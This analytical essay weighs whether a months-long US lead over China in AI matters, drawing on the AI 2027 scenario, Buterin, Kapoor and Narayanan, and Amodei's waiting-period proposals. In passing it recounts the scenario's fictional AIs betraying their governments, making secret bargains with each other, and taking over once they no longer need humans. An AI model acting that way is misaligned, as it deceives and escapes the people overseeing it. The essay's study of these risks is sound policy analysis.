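Xi shares some concerns with the scenario's General Secretary. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech to the 2026 World AI Conference suggests that the wording may show growing worry about unpredictable AI systems. But it also points to an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal that seems to define human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power. Xi may therefore want limits on AI for reasons that have little to do with a race to superintelligence.

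When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision made with AI.

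None of these agreements limits chips, training or research, so they shouldn't change the lag. A later deal to slow only the most advanced labs would shorten it, because Chinese companies could keep catching up. In November, American policy instead aimed to preserve the lead. AsiaOne reported that Bessent wanted American labs to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met.

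## Whether a lead of months would decide anything

American policy aims to keep China behind, which makes sense only if a lead is useful. AI 2027 argues that a short lag becomes a large capability gap once AI does the research, and that such a gap gives the leader power over its rival. The scenario's multipliers for AI research speed are relevant only to the first claim. A better AI can design a weapon or plan a campaign, but somebody still has to build the weapon and carry out the plan.

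Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, takes the capability gap seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but that faster-than-exponential growth increases the leader's advantage. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as the date t approaches T. A year before T, a follower three months behind has an AI 80% as capable as the leader's. Three months before T, the follower's AI is half as capable, and one month before, a quarter. Buterin's worst case was a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold increase in compute, that let its discoverer find every other improvement first and take over. His criticism of AI 2027 is mostly about what the leader could do without such a leap.

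### What the lead achieves in the story

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers by February 2027, and thousands of copies can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The Defense Department considers this a critical advantage, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. In August, when the US lead is two months, defence officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. Leaders in Beijing also expect small differences in AI to become critical gaps in military capability, and the General Secretary later fears that the Americans could use AI to bring down his government.

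AI 2027 largely endorses its characters' view. It predicts that the leading country will, by default, gain a decisive technological and military advantage, leaving the other to choose between war, a deal and something close to surrender.

The United States does not win outright in 2028 in either ending. In both, the Chinese AI is weaker but keeps enough power to make a deal.

The size of the lead also does little to explain who does well in the story. Whether a country's AI is loyal matters more than a few months of lead. The American lead is larger in the race ending, where almost everyone dies, Americans included, than in the slowdown ending, where a world government forms under American control. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 reports its secret bargain with DeepCent-2 to the White House, while DeepCent-2 betrays China.

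The lead does affect the terms of the deal between the two countries' AIs. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is stronger, so it secures the larger share and a change of government in China. The General Secretary was right to fear this outcome, which his own AI helps bring about.

The characters' fears are reasonable, because nobody in October 2027 knows what superintelligence will do to nuclear deterrence, and a country that guesses wrong may not get another chance. But those fears don't justify the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, it loses its lead in December and regains it in February, which doesn't give China enough time to do anything decisive. Losing the lead for two months harms the Americans far less than keeping Agent-4 does in the other ending.

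This evidence is limited because both endings are invented. OpenBrain also recovers only after the president gives the company most of its competitors' compute. DeepCent draws level but never gets far ahead, so neither ending shows what China would do with a long lead.

### Factories take longer than software

In the race ending, more than two years pass between superintelligence and the AIs' takeover. Lifland told AXRP that an industrial explosion follows the intelligence explosion in 2028, as robots build more robots. The AIs wait to act until they are almost certain that they could survive without humans.

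A head start of a few months matters less in manufacturing than in software unless manufacturing also becomes extremely fast. If each country's stock of robots doubles every year, a country that starts three months earlier has 19% more robots than an otherwise identical rival. If the stock doubles every month, it has eight times as many. But a rival with twice the industrial capacity can start one doubling time later and still keep level. China is the world's largest manufacturer, so if doubling is slow, its factories could offset a good deal of American progress in AI.

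Cotra (2026) thinks that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes down to this kind of speed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, she suggests that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but expect it to transform the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring a takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields like batteries, materials and robotics would make each year if AI could do all their intellectual work from 2028. If they would make two, a three-month lead is worth six months of ordinary progress in physical technology, and if they would make a hundred, it is worth 25 years.

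In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should count for so little. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". AI 2027's answer is that superintelligence would build the factories and weapons very quickly. But Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, we should assume that the United States would still control it. In AI 2027's race ending, the United States loses control of its AI.

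### Whether the follower could defend itself

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though AI also transforms medicine and other technology within a few years. Most critics had concentrated on the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo (2025) copied Buterin's text to LessWrong, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, to annotate it.

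He argued that some of this technology would help defenders. Better air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light and constant testing for pathogens could make a biological attack much less effective. An AI working for an individual user could warn them about attempts at manipulation. AI can also find software flaws for the people who fix them, and there is already some evidence for this, since Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix an unusual number of flaws. But they had the model because Anthropic chose to give it to them, and an American company probably wouldn't do the same for the Chinese army.

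If defence were hopeless, it might make sense to help one trustworthy side get far ahead and stop everyone else from catching up. Buterin thought this policy was dangerous because nobody could resist the winner if its leaders, or its AI, turned out to be untrustworthy. He preferred to spread defensive technology widely, though he still favoured slowing down superintelligence. On this view, the United States has less reason to want a long lead or to panic about a short one.

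Lifland's AXRP interview suggests how the team would answer part of this. He said the bioweapon was just the mechanism they had chosen, and that he considered the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. Air filters, for example, won't protect people from an AI that controls the filters. This reply is strong for an AI takeover but weaker for the American lead over China, because a country under attack from a foreign rival still runs its own defences, at least until its AI changes sides, as DeepCent-2 does.

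Buterin's defences also have to be in place before an attack. An AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but somebody must make millions of them and persuade building owners to install them. A cyberattack needs far less cooperation than these defences do. A small military unit could start using a new model within days, while thousands of hospitals and power companies would need much longer to update their systems. The lead is therefore most dangerous where the attacker can act quickly and the defender depends on many slow organisations.

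### The speed of organisations

Slow organisations could also limit how much the leader gains from its AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs.

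Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. They compared AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. If AI is like electricity, a country that gets a better model three months early gains very little, because its companies and ministries will need years to make full use of either model.

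Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI will speed up research as much as AI 2027 assumes. They see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. But their argument about organisations doesn't depend on this doubt, because even if AI multiplied the speed of research by 250, an army would still have to buy the results, test them and train people to use them.

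The scenario includes some of this friction. The Defense Department begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration. In August 2027, the military still hasn't connected the latest models to its command networks. The authors expect competition to overcome such delays. Lifland told AXRP that a country that didn't put its AIs in charge and build up its industry would lose to one that did.

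The two sides therefore disagree about what governments would do when frightened. Institutions can change faster in war than in peacetime, so normal procurement times probably overstate how long adoption would take. But putting a superintelligence that nobody fully trusts in charge of an army is harder than adopting an ordinary new weapon. The argument that adoption would be too slow seems convincing for a lead of a few months but less so for a lead of years, because even slow organisations would eventually adopt the technology.

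One could accept the scenario's forecast of AI research and still agree with Kapoor and colleagues about power. For the US–China lead, this combination would mean an enormous capability gap that changes the balance of power only slowly. However, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027.

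### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can also use its lead for safety work, but the months it spends checking its AI no longer give it an advantage over China.

OpenBrain's slowdown uses up the whole lead, and Lifland told AXRP that even then the company can't be very confident that its new AIs are safe. The AI 2027 team tried for some time to write a more robust good ending, in which things went well even though a slowdown of two or three months wasn't enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't find one that seemed realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too difficult to make. The slowdown ending therefore depends partly on luck, because the safety problem is small enough to solve in the time available.

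Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes giving up a little of the American lead with each new model instead of waiting for an emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

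In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could later extend this period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, which Amodei said could grow over time.

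#### What a waiting period costs

With a 60-day wait, the AI that helps with research is about two months older than the company's best one. This slows research only a little while models improve slowly, but more as they improve faster. Based on the scenario's multipliers, OpenBrain's research in September 2027 would go at less than half the speed if it had to use its July model.

How much waiting would reduce OpenBrain's advantage depends on the size of its lead. If DeepCent is two months behind and doesn't wait, a 60-day wait leaves OpenBrain doing research with an AI no better than DeepCent's, and compute becomes its only advantage. If China is about six months behind, as the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026, an American company that waits 60 to 90 days still has a research AI three or four months ahead of China's best.

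Two analyses estimate the total delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Like Lifland, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the agreement between the two estimates isn't independent confirmation.

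| Wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
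| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model arrives later and then has its own wait. But it is shorter than the sum of the waits because research continues with the previous model. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered even 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

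Anthropic has delayed a training run by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this causes a median delay of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

None of these measures would produce the delay of a year or two that Amodei wanted, but they could still use up much of the American lead. If China would otherwise be six months behind and doesn't slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months leaves the US only 1 to 2.5 months ahead when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. China would probably slow down somewhat too, because its progress depends partly on copying American models.

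A longer wait would use up more of the American lead. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) noted that the AI Futures Project had earlier suggested that companies use only AIs trained at least nine months before. If China were six months behind, American researchers would then be working with AIs about three months behind China's best, unless China accepted a similar rule.

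#### Amodei's answer about China

Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and reports that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. In September, Amodei had asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to datacentres.

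A lag of about six months supports Amodei's claim that the United States can wait 60 to 90 days without losing its lead, but it doesn't support a delay of a year or two by American companies alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei and Lifland both accept that the United States is ahead. They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

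Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, a combination China may be reluctant to accept. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing dismissed the September proposal in those terms. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Stronger controls might give Washington more to bargain with and American companies more time for safety work. But if Washington insists on keeping its whole lead, China has little reason to agree to a slowdown that would give both countries the years Lifland thinks they need.
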